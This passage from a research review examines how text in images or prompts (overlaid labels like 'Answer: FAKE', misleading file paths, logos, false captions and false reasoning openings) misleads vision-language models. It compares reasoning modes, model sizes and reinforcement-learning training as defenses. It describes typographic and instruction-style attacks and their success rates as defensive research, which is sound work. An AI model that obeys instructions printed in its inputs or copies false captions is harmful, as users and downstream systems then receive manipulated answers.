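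The same rise in the error rate can also reflect different changes in behavior. In Modern Standard Arabic, switching from answer first to reasoning first raised Fanar-Oryx's accuracy on true statements from 64% to 77% but lowered its accuracy on false ones from 95% to 78%. The model became more likely to answer "true" whether or not the statement was true. AIN became less accurate on both, falling from 92% to 71% on true statements and from 77% to 54% on false ones. That looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a greater tendency to accept false statements.

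Formatting may partly explain AIN's result. Mousi and colleagues counted any output in the wrong format as an error, even if it contained the right verdict. If AIN broke the format more often when it had to write its reasoning first, its error rate would rise without any change in its judgment of the picture. The statements also add noise. When annotators checked about 15% of the collection, their raw agreement on whether a statement fitted its picture was only 77.5%. This affects all three prompts, so it makes the absolute error rates less reliable than the differences between prompts.

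Mousi and colleagues show that reasoning can overturn a correct visual judgment. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B judged the statement that star anise is commonly used in Middle Eastern cuisine and is visible in a chicken biryani. It answered "true" when it gave the verdict first. When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise in the picture but answered "false" on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking. In another example, it identified the colorful lanterns in a scene but rejected the statement that they were the most prominent feature, because the architecture covered more of the picture.

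The model identified the relevant object in both cases, but its reasoning changed the criteria for counting the statement as true. The star anise case is debatable because the statement makes a claim about cuisine as well as the picture, and a careful reader might also object to it.

These examples are also rejections of true statements, while the main measure counts errors on false ones. They aren't typical of how Qwen handles true statements either, since its English accuracy on those was slightly higher with reasoning first (93%) than with the answer first (91%). The examples show how reasoning can go wrong, but they don't explain the error rates in the table.

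The same kind of shift could happen with a written label. A model asked what object is in the picture might reason about why someone would put a note saying "taxi" beside it, and end up answering a question about the note. Mousi and colleagues' images don't test this.

### Step-by-step prompts against written labels

There is little direct evidence on whether asking for step-by-step reasoning helps when text in an image contradicts the picture. Chung and colleagues cite two works that they say propose it as a defense. The first, an early version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, uses prompts that ask for descriptions of the image but never for step-by-step reasons. The second, Defense-Prefix, adds a learned token before the class names in CLIP, according to Lu and colleagues. CLIP writes no text, so it can't reason step by step. The two citations therefore add no evidence beyond the describe-first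 results.

Chung and colleagues report one encouraging case from their driving scenes, though they did not test the defense. With misleading text in the image, Qwen-VL first recommended a dangerous action, then reconsidered as it discussed the risks. A test that scored only the initial answer would have missed the correction. A single example can't show how often such corrections happen.

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) used the inspect-first prompt that Lu and colleagues later tested. This prompt comes closer to asking for an assessment of the evidence, but it doesn't ask for an argument about whether to believe the label. The images carried logos or text associated with a wrong answer, including misspellings such as "senors" on a picture of someone who was not a senior. Across the models, prompts that included information about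 these additions lowered attack success by up to 15%, and text remained the most effective kind of addition.

Warning a model about misleading text may do much of what people hope to get from reasoning. In *What Color Is the Text?*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed models color words printed in a different color. On the harder color pairs, GPT-4o gave the written color 47.0% of the time when the question was printed in the image, compared with 12.5% when it was in the prompt. Adding a warning about the misleading text to the prompt cut such answers by up to 91%. They also tried a step-by-step prompt, but the only prompt result they list among their main findings is the warning's.

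Instructions about which source to trust can also matter in prompt-text conflicts. *MC-CXR* (2026) is a collection of chest X-rays paired with other information, some of it misleading. In a small pilot, GPT-5.5 received 73 cases that it had judged correctly from the image alone. With a direct-answer prompt, a misleading earlier report changed 54.8% of its answers and a misleading preliminary note changed 76.7%. Naming the image as the primary evidence made no clear difference (57.5% and 75.3%). Telling the model to prefer the image when it conflicted with the context reduced the switching. None of these instructions included a request for reasons.

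Experiments with chain-of-thought prompts are harder to interpret when the prompts include other help, as they often do. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) studies conflicts between supplied context and a model's memory. Its chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to consider both sources, along with two worked examples, one that follows the context and one that follows memory. *When Prompts Mislead* (2026) pairs images of the retina with false diagnoses in the prompt. In its chain-of-thought condition, the model has to describe the visible lesions step by step, which is also describe-first prompting. If a model did better with either prompt, the improvement could come entirely from the advice about sources or from the description, rather than from the reasoning.

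## Does the same model follow the label more often with its reasoning mode on?

In the most direct test so far, models usually followed the misleading text more often with reasoning mode on. In the experiment on detecting AI-generated images described above, Lee and colleagues ran three models in both direct and reasoning mode on the same images with the same misleading text. Reasoning mode had the higher attack success rate in 42 of 48 comparisons. Since both modes use the same weights, the difference can't come from extra training. The result is much less certain to carry over to the clock and taxi examples, because judging whether an image is real is an unusual task.

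### The experiment

The images came from two collections. Ivy-Fake supplied 1,250 real photographs and 1,250 AI-generated images, and GenImage supplied 909 and 1,000. Every conflict was typographic. Real photographs received an overlay suggesting that they were fake, and generated images received one suggesting that they were real. There were four kinds of overlay:

- Class label: the word REAL or FAKE.
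- Instruction: "Answer: REAL" or "Answer: FAKE".
- File path: the address of an image file in a folder named after the wrong class.
- Logo: that of the photo agency Getty Images, to suggest a real photograph, or that of Google's AI model Gemini, to suggest a generated one.

The control text uses random words, such as "piano basket", with the same style and number of characters as the instruction, so it covers about as much of the picture.

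The three models tested in both modes were BusterX++, a specialized detector trained with reinforcement learning to explain its verdicts, and two general-purpose open models, Qwen3.8-24B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. The 48 comparisons cover every combination of these three models, two collections, two directions of attack and four overlays. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were also tested, but in only one setting each, so the experiment does not show how reasoning mode affects commercial models.

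On the real photographs in Ivy-Fake, the word FAKE overturned 42.39% of Qwen3.8's correct verdicts in direct mode and 87.07% in reasoning mode. For BusterX++, the figures were 75.81% and 91.89%. Across each model's 16 comparisons, reasoning mode raised the attack success rate by an average of about 20 percentage points for Qwen3.8, 18 for BusterX++ and 3 for GLM.

### Does the increase survive a fairer count?

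Qwen3.8's two success rates refer to different sets of photographs: the 1,163 it recognized as real in direct mode when no text was added, and the 967 it recognized in reasoning mode.

This doesn't explain the increase. At least 880 of the 1,250 photographs must belong to both sets. Reasoning mode resisted the label on only 125 photographs, so it followed the label on at least 85.8% of the shared ones. Direct mode followed the label on 493 photographs, or at most 56.0% of the shared ones. For BusterX++, the same calculation gives at least 91.3% for reasoning mode and at most 90.4% for direct mode, so reasoning mode still followed the label more often, though the difference could be very small.

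Dividing by all the real photographs, including those the model got wrong from the start, also makes the modes comparable. The table shows the result for Ivy-Fake after subtracting the share that the random words overturned.

| | Qwen3.8, direct | Qwen3.8, reasoning | BusterX++, direct | BusterX++, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, real photographs | 93.0% | 77.4% | 93.9% | 84.8% |
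| Attack success rate, FAKE label | 42.4% | 87.1% | 75.8% | 91.9% |
| Share of all photographs overturned by the label | 39.4% | 67.4% | 71.2% | 77.9% |
| Share overturned by random words | 14.7% | 19.0% | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Label minus random words | 24.7 | 48.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 |
| Instruction minus random words | 18.1 | 52.0 | 42.8 | 62.0 |

Qwen3.8's increase mostly remains after subtracting the effect of random words unrelated to the question. BusterX++'s increase disappears, because the random words also misled it more often in reasoning mode. The instruction still did considerably more damage in reasoning mode for both models, and the random words match the instruction, rather than the label, in length. Subtraction is a rough correction, since the label and the random words may change the models' answers on different photographs.

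Reasoning mode is worse in 37 of the 48 comparisons, with two ties, when overturned verdicts are measured as a share of all images. It is worse in 38 when the result for random words is also subtracted. Three of the comparisons that reversed when measured as a share of all images involve file paths on real photographs, which overturned about 90% or more of the correct verdicts in both modes. When nearly every correct verdict is overturned, the mode that started with more correct verdicts loses more of them.

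Reasoning mode made Qwen3.8 and BusterX++ more likely to answer "fake", as both did worse on real photographs and better on generated images. This shift might also explain part of the result, because a label can more easily change a model's verdict on a real photograph if the model already leans toward "fake". But the same shift should make verdicts on generated images harder to change, and on Ivy-Fake they were easier to change. From direct mode to reasoning mode, the share of correct verdicts on generated images that the word REAL overturned rose from 43.32% to 68.78% for Qwen3.8 and from 24.81% to 42.75% for BusterX++.

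Lee and colleagues counted unfinished and invalid answers as failed attacks. Long reasoning traces are more likely to be cut off, so if this rule biases the comparison, it probably makes the model look more resistant with reasoning mode on.

### Where reasoning mode did better

Reasoning mode had the lower attack success rate in six comparisons.

| Model | Images | Overlay | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
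| GLM | Ivy-Fake, real | Class label | 81.92% | 77.36% |
| GLM | GenImage, real | Class label | 82.02% | 65.35% |
| GLM | GenImage, real | Instruction | 93.89% | 91.51% |
| Qwen3.8 | GenImage, generated | Class label | 44.89% | 34.99% |
| Qwen3.8 | GenImage, generated | File path | 16.03% | 11.49% |
| Qwen3.8 | GenImage, generated | Logo | 49.92% | 26.11% |

Qwen3.8's exceptions all come from images on which reasoning also raised its clean accuracy, from 65.5% to 76.6%. But reasoning does not always protect a model when it raises clean accuracy. BusterX++'s clean accuracy on the same images rose even more, from 71.0% to 93.2%, and all four overlays still worked better against its reasoning mode. The instruction also worked better against Qwen3.8's reasoning mode on these images (64.36%, up from 50.99%).

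GLM's results are weaker evidence than its 13 increases suggest. Six of the increases are smaller than one percentage point. On the generated images in Ivy-Fake, the label REAL overturned 29 verdicts in each mode, and the rate rose from 5.88% to 5.95% only because reasoning mode had started with six fewer correct verdicts. The logo overturned 23 in each mode. GLM's larger increases are mostly on the generated images in GenImage, but it recognized so few of these that the rates are based on 95 images in one mode and 100 in the other. Without the four comparisons on those images, GLM's average success rate is 0.4 points lower in reasoning mode.

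The 48 comparisons reuse the same three models and images, so they aren't 48 independent pieces of evidence. They are better summarized as showing a large increase in how often two of the models follow the label and almost no increase for the third. A fourth model could behave like GLM.

### Is authenticity a special case?

Telling whether an image is real is hard. Without any overlay, the general-purpose models recognized only 39% to 53% of the generated images in Ivy-Fake. By contrast, when Westerhoff and colleagues hid the writing on the sticky notes in their SCAM photographs, every chat model they tested named at least 97% of the objects correctly. A model that can't answer from the picture has more reason to rely on the text, with reasoning on or off.

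The text can also be real evidence. A folder name may come from whoever saved the file, and a Gemini logo may be a watermark. The model has no information indicating that a researcher added them. Some of the answers counted as errors in this experiment are therefore ones that a sensible person might give if they couldn't see the image clearly. However, a note reading "taxi" is not evidence about the clock next to it.

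The models did not give all such evidence equal weight. In reasoning mode, a path pointing to a "fake" folder overturned 99.17% of Qwen3.8's correct verdicts on the real photographs in Ivy-Fake, while a path pointing to a "real" folder overturned 22.17% on the generated images. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the model's response treats a path implying AI generation as evidence but dismisses one claiming authenticity as misleading. This difference in treatment is defensible, because someone passing off a generated image has a motive to mark it as real, while few people have a motive to mark their own photographs as fake.

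The overlay "Answer: FAKE" contains no information about where the image came from, so following it is harder to excuse. Some of the largest differences between the modes occurred with this overlay. On the real photographs in Ivy-Fake, turning reasoning on raised its success rate from 35.25% to 91.83% for Qwen3.8 and from 54.77% to 92.17% for BusterX++. The effect of reasoning mode therefore doesn't depend on the text being plausible evidence. It may partly reflect a greater tendency to follow instructions printed on the picture, which is a different failure from accepting a label as true. The plain class label is the closest match to the sticky note, and with that overlay the corrected increase is clear only for Qwen3.8.

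Lee and colleagues also ran the reverse test on two other specialized detectors, Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++, printing text that pointed to the correct class on 100 images that each had misclassified. The correct label fixed 64% of Ivy-xDetector's errors and 61% of Veritas++'s, while random words fixed 38% and 15%. Random words fixed so many of Ivy-xDetector's errors because almost any text pushed it toward "real". They fixed 74% of its errors on real photographs but 2% on generated images, where the correct label fixed 44%.

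The detectors thus follow overlaid text whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy could only go up in this test, because it used only images that the detectors had originally got wrong. Repeating the test on Qwen3.8 in both modes would be informative. If reasoning mode gained as much from true labels as it lost to false ones, its problem would be that it gives text more weight. If it followed false labels more than direct mode does, but true ones no more, the fault would have to lie in the reasoning itself.

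### Do larger models resist better?

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues also tested model size, and their results seem to contradict SCAM. They ran three sizes of Qwen3.5, all in reasoning mode, on 100 real and 100 generated images from Ivy-Fake. The table gives attack success rates.

| Overlay and images | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, real | 56.67% | 90.36% | 88.75% |
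| Instruction, real | 74.44% | 93.98% | 97.50% |
| File path, real | 86.67% | 98.80% | 100.00% |
| Logo, real | 53.33% | 75.90% | 73.75% |
| Label, generated | 60.00% | 65.15% | 65.91% |
| Instruction, generated | 74.00% | 90.91% | 86.36% |
| File path, generated | 38.00% | 30.30% | 36.36% |
| Logo, generated | 64.00% | 28.79% | 39.77% |

One of the two larger models was the easiest to mislead in six of the eight rows, although average clean accuracy rose with size. Most of the increase came between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The samples are small, with the smallest model's rates on generated images based on 50 images, but a jump from 57% to 90% on the label is too large to attribute to chance.

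SCAM contains 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, with 206 different words or phrases on the notes. Larger language models usually did better on it, but in the LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3 families only the largest version beat the smallest. LLaVA-1.6 named 58.4% of the labeled objects correctly with 7 billion parameters, 58.0% with 13 billion and 84.9% with 34 billion. Gemma 3 scored 58.1% with 4 billion, 52.0% with 12 billion and 81.7% with 27 billion. Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, lower than the largest LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3 models.

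The two experiments differ in both task and mode. In SCAM, the object is clearly visible and the models had to answer with a single letter. In the authenticity test, the picture often provides little evidence for the answer, and the models reasoned at length. A larger language model may well be better both at recognizing that a note isn't the object beside it and at drawing conclusions from a label when it has little other evidence, in which case both findings would be correct. Running the three Qwen3.5 models on SCAM in both modes would separate the effect of the task from that of reasoning.

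The way the text was added is a less likely explanation. Lee and colleagues added their text digitally, while the SCAM notes are handwritten, but Westerhoff and colleagues also made a digital version of every note. On average, a chat model's result was the same for both versions of about 81% of the photographs.

### Labels on objects in plain view

SCAM can't show what reasoning mode does because its prompt restricts answers to "(a) or (b), nothing else". Westerhoff and colleagues added the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks", but the models remained about as easy to mislead. Recent models also have little room to improve on these photographs. GPT-4.1-mini's score was near-perfect, and the older GPT-4o scored 96.8% without reasoning first, so comparing modes on such models could reveal harm from reasoning but hardly any benefit.

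In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) added a misleading word to everyday photographs that already contained writing. They placed the word away from the existing text and asked which of four objects was present. The added word was always one of the wrong options. They also asked questions about the original writing, so a model can't succeed by ignoring all text. Qwen3-VL-8B identified 96.1% of the objects without the added word and 72.4% with it. When the word named something closely related to the object, the model identified 66.2%.

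They tried the two-step description prompt from TypoD, which they call chain-of-thought, but did not test a reasoning mode. The table gives accuracy on object questions with the misleading word present and on questions about the writing without it.

| Model | Objects: direct / describe first | Writing: direct / describe first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7 / 71.4 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3 / 78.7 | 54.5 / 50.5 |
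| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3 / 57.6 | 72.3 / 71.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 59.2 / 73.8 | 65.5 / 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9 / 76.1 | 84.6 / 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 72.1 |

Describing the image first helped four of the six models on the object questions but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by more than eight points. That model's clean accuracy didn't change, so the extra writing made it more susceptible to the label rather than worse at recognizing objects. The same prompt helped it slightly when it had to list the objects freely instead of choosing a letter, so the harm may depend on the question format. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of a reasoning mode, but it shows that text written before the answer can hurt a fairly recent model even when the object is clearly visible.

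The prompt also made reading less accurate, which the TypoD results could not show. Both Qwen models lost 12 to 13 points on questions about the writing. The prompt directs the model to colors and shapes, so it is poorly suited to questions about text, such as the words on a shop sign.

Waseda and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning the models on 16,000 examples. Half of the examples required the model to ignore the added word, and the other half required it to read the right text despite that word. Qwen3-VL-8B then identified 98.7% of the objects with the misleading word present, while its score on questions about the writing stayed at 84%. It answered the object questions with a letter or a list of names and wrote no reasoning first, so a model doesn't need a reasoning trace to decide when to trust text.

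Training only the language model worked almost as well as training the whole system. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the object questions from 65.9% to 98.5%, whereas training only the vision encoder lowered accuracy to 62.3%. Evidently, the encoder already provided enough information about the object. A reasoning mode also acts on the language model, so it could in principle make the same correction, but the results for Qwen3.8 suggest that it doesn't by default.

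### When the written text is right

A test of the reverse conflict counts against one explanation for the results on authenticity, that reasoning mode makes models rely more on written text. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated 781 scenes in which a sign or label carries a misspelled word, such as "ieopard" for "leopard", and asked models to copy the text exactly. The correct answer is the text as written, but the scene suggests the usual spelling.

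The comparison is between Qwen3-VL's "Instruct" models and its "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. These are separately trained models, not two modes of one model, so training may account for some of the difference.

| Size of Qwen3-VL | Corrected the spelling: Instruct / Thinking | Copied the text exactly: Instruct / Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 19.5% / 37.9% | 62.2% / 48.5% |
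| 32 billion | 27.5% / 44.4% | 61.0% / 47.5% |
| 235 billion | 32.4% / 32.3% | 61.2% / 62.4% |

At the two smaller sizes, the Thinking models followed the printed text less often than the Instruct models. In one trace, the 8-billion-parameter model first reads "uher" correctly, then questions it and answers "usher". So these models don't always give writing more weight. They may instead favor whatever makes the most sense of the situation, such as a real word on a sign or a label that resolves doubt about a photograph's origin. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tests it.

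Much of the correction does not depend on the scene around the sign. When Cheng, Wu and Chang covered everything except the sign with gray, the 32-billion-parameter Thinking model still corrected 24.3% of the words. They did not run this test on its Instruct counterpart, so the difference between the two models' correction rates could come from the scene or just from a stronger tendency to fix typos.

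*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) found a similar gap when the competing text was an earlier written answer instead of a label in the image. Thinking models were less likely than Instruct models to update that answer to fit the current picture. They updated it 22.6% of the time versus 44.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 31.8% versus 60.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and 52.5% versus 56.9% for Kimi-VL. The Thinking and Instruct models are again separately trained versions.

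### Current frontier models

Text in visual input can still mislead recent commercial models. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) tampered with the speech and on-screen text in videos, and the attack success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 9.53% to 43.41%. The two rates are for different attacks, not for reasoning mode on and off.

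*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) compares Claude models with thinking on and off, but the false statement was in the prompt, not the image. The models were told that the shape on one side was slightly larger, then asked which looked larger. On control images, where the side named was random, Claude Sonnet chose that side in 84% of the answers that picked one, whether thinking was on or off. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

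The same experiment contains a result in favor of reasoning, since a warning about the illusion worked better when the models could think first. But when Sonnet was free to think, it did so in only 31% of calls, so a score for "reasoning mode" can consist largely of direct answers. A comparison that doesn't record which calls produced a trace may therefore show no effect because the model seldom reasoned.

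## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning make models harder to mislead?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't reliably make a model harder to mislead. Training on conflicts between text and picture works much better, at least for the kind of conflict the model trained on. Nearly all of this evidence concerns text in the prompt that contradicts the picture. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the most detailed tests, put false statements in the prompt or at the start of the model's reasoning trace, but never in the image.

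### What a reward for the final answer teaches

The usual reward depends on whether the model's answer *a* matches the known correct one, *a\**, and not on its trace *r*:

R(*r*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *a\**, and 0 otherwise

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets no extra reward for comparing a caption with the picture, and it can earn more by ignoring the picture. Suppose that each training question comes with a caption, that a share *p* of the captions are true, and that the model reads the picture correctly with probability *v*. Copying the caption earns an average reward of *p*, while using only the picture earns *v*. If *p* is 0.95 and *v* is 0.8, copying earns more, and training will make the model more dependent on captions. Using the picture earns more only if captions are wrong more often than the model misreads the picture.

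If the training questions have no captions, the habit of trusting captions over pictures never leads to different answers from the habit of trusting pictures over captions, so both earn the same reward. Any gain in resistance to misleading captions would then be a side effect of better object recognition.

The training method can also fail to reinforce good behavior. Zhao and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, in which the model attempts each question several times (eight in their case) and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight answers are right, no attempt scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that question, even if it checked the caption in only one attempt.

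A model can become more accurate without relying more on the picture. In Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on medical images but worsened the model's visual grounding, meaning how far its answers depend on the image. This case involved no conflict between text and image. One test shuffled the images and counted how often the answers changed.

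### False captions and false starts

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. The training differed between them. ViGoRL, for instance, learned to tie its reasoning steps to coordinates in the picture. The questions were about counts, positions, distances and directions, such as how many chairs are in a room. There were three conditions:

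- Misleading caption: the prompt includes a false sentence such as "This is an image with five chairs." The wrong answer in it is usually a random choice from the options.
- Misleading start: a similar false claim opens the model's own trace.
- Suppressed reasoning: a short, empty trace, with no false claim in it, discourages the model from reasoning.

Only the misleading caption is a prompt-text conflict.

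Both kinds of false text lowered accuracy substantially, although some models lost much less than others. The uninformative caption "This is an image." left accuracy almost unchanged, so the drop came from what the text said and not just its presence. A true caption raised accuracy substantially. The same pattern appeared with InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family, and with a version of it fine-tuned for spatial reasoning.

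Adding a disclaimer along the lines of "But I could be wrong" to the false caption recovered part of the lost accuracy, as did adding "But I think" to the misleading start. However, the disclaimer lowered accuracy when the caption was true. A model that checked the caption against the picture should not do worse when a true caption comes with a disclaimer. These models seem to trust a caption more or less depending on how confident it sounds, so a disclaimer reduces both the harm from false captions and the benefit from true ones.

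Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure" to the multiple-choice test to check whether the models noticed the conflict but had no way to express doubt. The models chose it between 0.3% and 9.9% of the time on average with a misleading caption, compared with 0.6% to 8.1% without one. The caption slightly lowered average accuracy for all five models but did not make them noticeably more hesitant. The largest increase in "I'm not sure" answers for any model was less than three points.

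Weak perception of the picture only partly explains why false captions misled the models. Zhao and colleagues recorded the probability that each model gave the correct option before they added any false text. They then compared the questions each model still answered correctly with those on which the text misled it. Given one question of each kind, the one the model still answered correctly had the higher starting probability 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The captions also overturned some answers in which the models had been fairly confident.

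### Comparison with the starting model

Determining whether reinforcement learning made the models easier or harder to mislead requires a comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, which an extra experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides. The model had to draw a box around a described object, such as a girl in a pink shirt, while a misleading caption mentioned "an object" on the opposite side of the image. The table shows how much of the overlap between the model's box and the correct one was lost, and how often the caption moved the center of the box toward the side it mentioned.

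| Model | Boxes at least half right, no false text | Overlap lost, false caption | Box moved toward caption's side | Overlap lost, false start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 86.4% | 6% | 34% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 31% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | 13% | 32% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 57% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 49.7% | 52% | 70% | 19% |

None of the four reasoning-trained models resisted the caption better than the model they came from, and SpaceR and Video-R1 did far worse. They were also worse at the task without any false text, so the training may have damaged their general ability to place boxes. Video-R1's box moved toward the caption's side in 70% of cases, which suggests that the caption was steering it. SpaceR's 80% loss after a false start is harder to interpret. Its box moved in the suggested direction only 45% of the time, so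 the false start may have caused much of that loss by disrupting the model rather than steering it.

The caption doesn't necessarily contradict the picture either. A picture with the girl on the left can easily have another object on the right, which would make the caption true but unhelpful.

The same experiment also tested two models from the other family. The false caption reduced InternVL3-8B's overlap by 20%, but it reduced the overlap of SenseNova-SI, the version fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, by only 2%. Unlike the models in the table, SenseNova-SI wasn't trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Training can therefore make a model much more resistant to a misleading caption without teaching it to do this, perhaps by improving its spatial perception.

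### Suppressing the reasoning

Across 25 comparisons (five models on five sets of questions), suppressing the reasoning traces lowered accuracy in 12, raised it in 12 and left it unchanged in one. Most changes were below two points. This suggests that these models did not rely on their traces to perceive the images correctly.

Skipping the reasoning trace led to the two largest changes on questions that require at least two steps, where one would expect reasoning to help most. SpaceR rose from 54.4% to 60.5% and ViGoRL from 56.0% to 61.2%. The starting model scored 61.2%, so skipping the trace roughly restored the accuracy that the two models had lost in training. The set has only about 310 questions, so SpaceR's gain is about 19 questions.

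On three broader sets of questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.4 points for VLAA-Thinker to a gain of 4.2 for Vision-R1. ViGoRL did better without its reasoning on all eight sets, which is hard to attribute to chance, although Zhao and colleagues describe the model as barely affected.

None of these questions came with false text. Zhao and colleagues did not test misleading captions with reasoning suppressed, so the comparison shows that the traces add little on ordinary visual questions, but not whether they protect against a misleading caption or worsen its effect. Lee and colleagues' comparison of direct and reasoning modes does address this, but for text in the image rather than captions.

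### Commercial models

Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on four commercial reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. False text lowered accuracy less in these models than in the open models, and a disclaimer often brought it back close to normal. The conclusions in their traces also matched their final answers more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the most robust.

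The misleading-start test is slightly different for the commercial models because outsiders can't write into their reasoning traces. Zhao and colleagues instead put the false start in the prompt and insisted that the model continue from it. A model that complied was following a user's instruction, which is more forgivable than failing to correct what looks like its own reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also excluded cases in which a commercial model returned no answer.

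Some of the remaining errors have little to do with perception. In its reasoning trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four bananas in a picture captioned "This is an image with zero bananas", but then treated the caption as the probable premise of a logic puzzle and answered zero. For another picture, captioned as showing two cats, it identified the second cat as a reflection and correctly answered one. The model detected the conflict both times but did not apply a consistent rule for which source to trust.

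All four commercial models are reasoning models, so their advantage over the five open ones can't come just from having a reasoning mode. The commercial models probably differ from a 7-billion-parameter open model in size, training data and almost everything else.

### What changes during training

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B so they could follow a single model through training. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.1 for the right format alone and 0 otherwise. The first run used about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting. The second added 2,100 geometry problems, on the theory that geometry requires sound reasoning. The training data in both runs contained no misleading text.

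Accuracy rose in both runs, and the geometry problems raised it further on most sets of questions. Accuracy with false captions and false starts also rose during training, though a false caption still lowered accuracy considerably. These results support a narrower claim than the warning in Zhao and colleagues' abstract that fine-tuning can erode robustness.

Consistency between the reasoning trace and the final answer clearly got worse, even on ordinary questions. In one example from SpaceR, the trace began with the false claim that the yellow apples in a picture were at the top. SpaceR continued from that claim and concluded "top", but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right". A reward based only on the final answer would give that output full marks. Among the five open models, those that best withstood a false opening claim were also the least consistent, which suggests that they often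 got the right answer by ignoring what they had just written.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged consistency in these tests. On 600 outputs that people also labeled, it matched the majority human label 91.8% of the time. In 41 of the 49 disagreements, it labeled an output inconsistent when most people had labeled it consistent, so the true level of inconsistency is probably a little lower than reported. This error wouldn't explain a decline in consistency during training unless it became more common on later outputs.

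In the third training run, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with extra text, split equally among false captions, true captions, false starts and true starts. The true ones are essential because a model trained only on false captions could learn to reject captions without looking at the picture.

This worked well for captions, bringing the model's accuracy with a false caption close to its accuracy without one. The model often began its trace with a neutral sentence and then described the scene afresh, much as it would under a describe-first prompt. In one case, the caption wrongly placed some books closer to the shelves than a lamp was, but the model went through each object's position and correctly chose the lamp. At other times, the new description just paraphrased the false caption.

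False starts remained more of a problem than false captions, although the model had seen as many of them in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can treat a caption as side information but strongly tends to continue a reasoning trace that has already begun. Accuracy under false captions improved during this run, but consistency still declined.

**Rewarding consistency.** The next change was to give credit only if the answer was correct and matched the conclusion of the trace:

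R(*r*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *a\** and *r* concludes *a*, and 0 otherwise (leaving out the small format reward)

Answers then stayed consistent with the traces, but models trained this way on data without false captions tended to rely too much on misleading text. The new reward penalizes a trace that contradicts the answer, but it gives the same score to a trace that repeats a true caption as to one that describes the picture.

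Training on misleading text had improved robustness and the second reward had preserved consistency, but training that combined them was unstable and often collapsed. In one example, the models were asked what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that said celery sticks. The model trained on misleading text without the second reward described the scene and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both wrote one sentence repeating the caption and answered "celery sticks".

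Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how easily the model can earn the reward. When the caption or start is true, the model can copy it to produce a correct answer and a matching trace with almost no effort. When the start is false, the model could previously ignore the trace and still earn the reward, but now it has to correct the false claim in writing, which it rarely manages. Most of the reward therefore comes from cases where copying works.

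Copying isn't the best strategy, though. Half of the added texts were false, so copying them earns an average of only 0.5 on those questions. A model that reads the picture correctly more than half the time, and reasons accordingly, would earn more. The collapse looks like a failure to find this better strategy. A model with stronger perception, or one that learned to check captions before the consistency reward was added, might avoid it, but neither has been shown to work here.

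Results also varied a great deal between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than between runs trained on different data, so small differences between runs deserve little weight. The near-complete recovery under false captions and the collapse of the combined training are more credible because they are large.

### Smaller cue gaps in other reasoning-trained models

Balasubramanian and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that models trained by reinforcement learning were harder to mislead. They asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera and gave them cues, including a hint in the prompt and a hint written on the image. Cue gaps were smaller in the models they class as trained by reinforcement learning (QVQ-72B, o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) than in ordinary chat models or models fine-tuned on written reasoning. But when the prompt included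 solved examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer, the cue gaps of the reinforcement-learning models grew, while those of the other models did not.

The two groups weren't matched, however. Three of the four reasoning-trained models are commercial, while all the others are open and most are much smaller. Two further tests, neither involving a text–image conflict, show how much this matters. In one, the model had to tell water birds from land birds, and the misleading cue was the background. In the other, it had to judge whether a person's hair was blond, and the cue was gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues list each model's accuracy on both tests, and the table gives average cue gaps in percentage points, calculated from those accuracies.

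| Models | Birds | Hair color |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 to 11 billion parameters (four models) | 39.3 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary, 72 and 78 billion (two models) | 18.0 | 6.0 |
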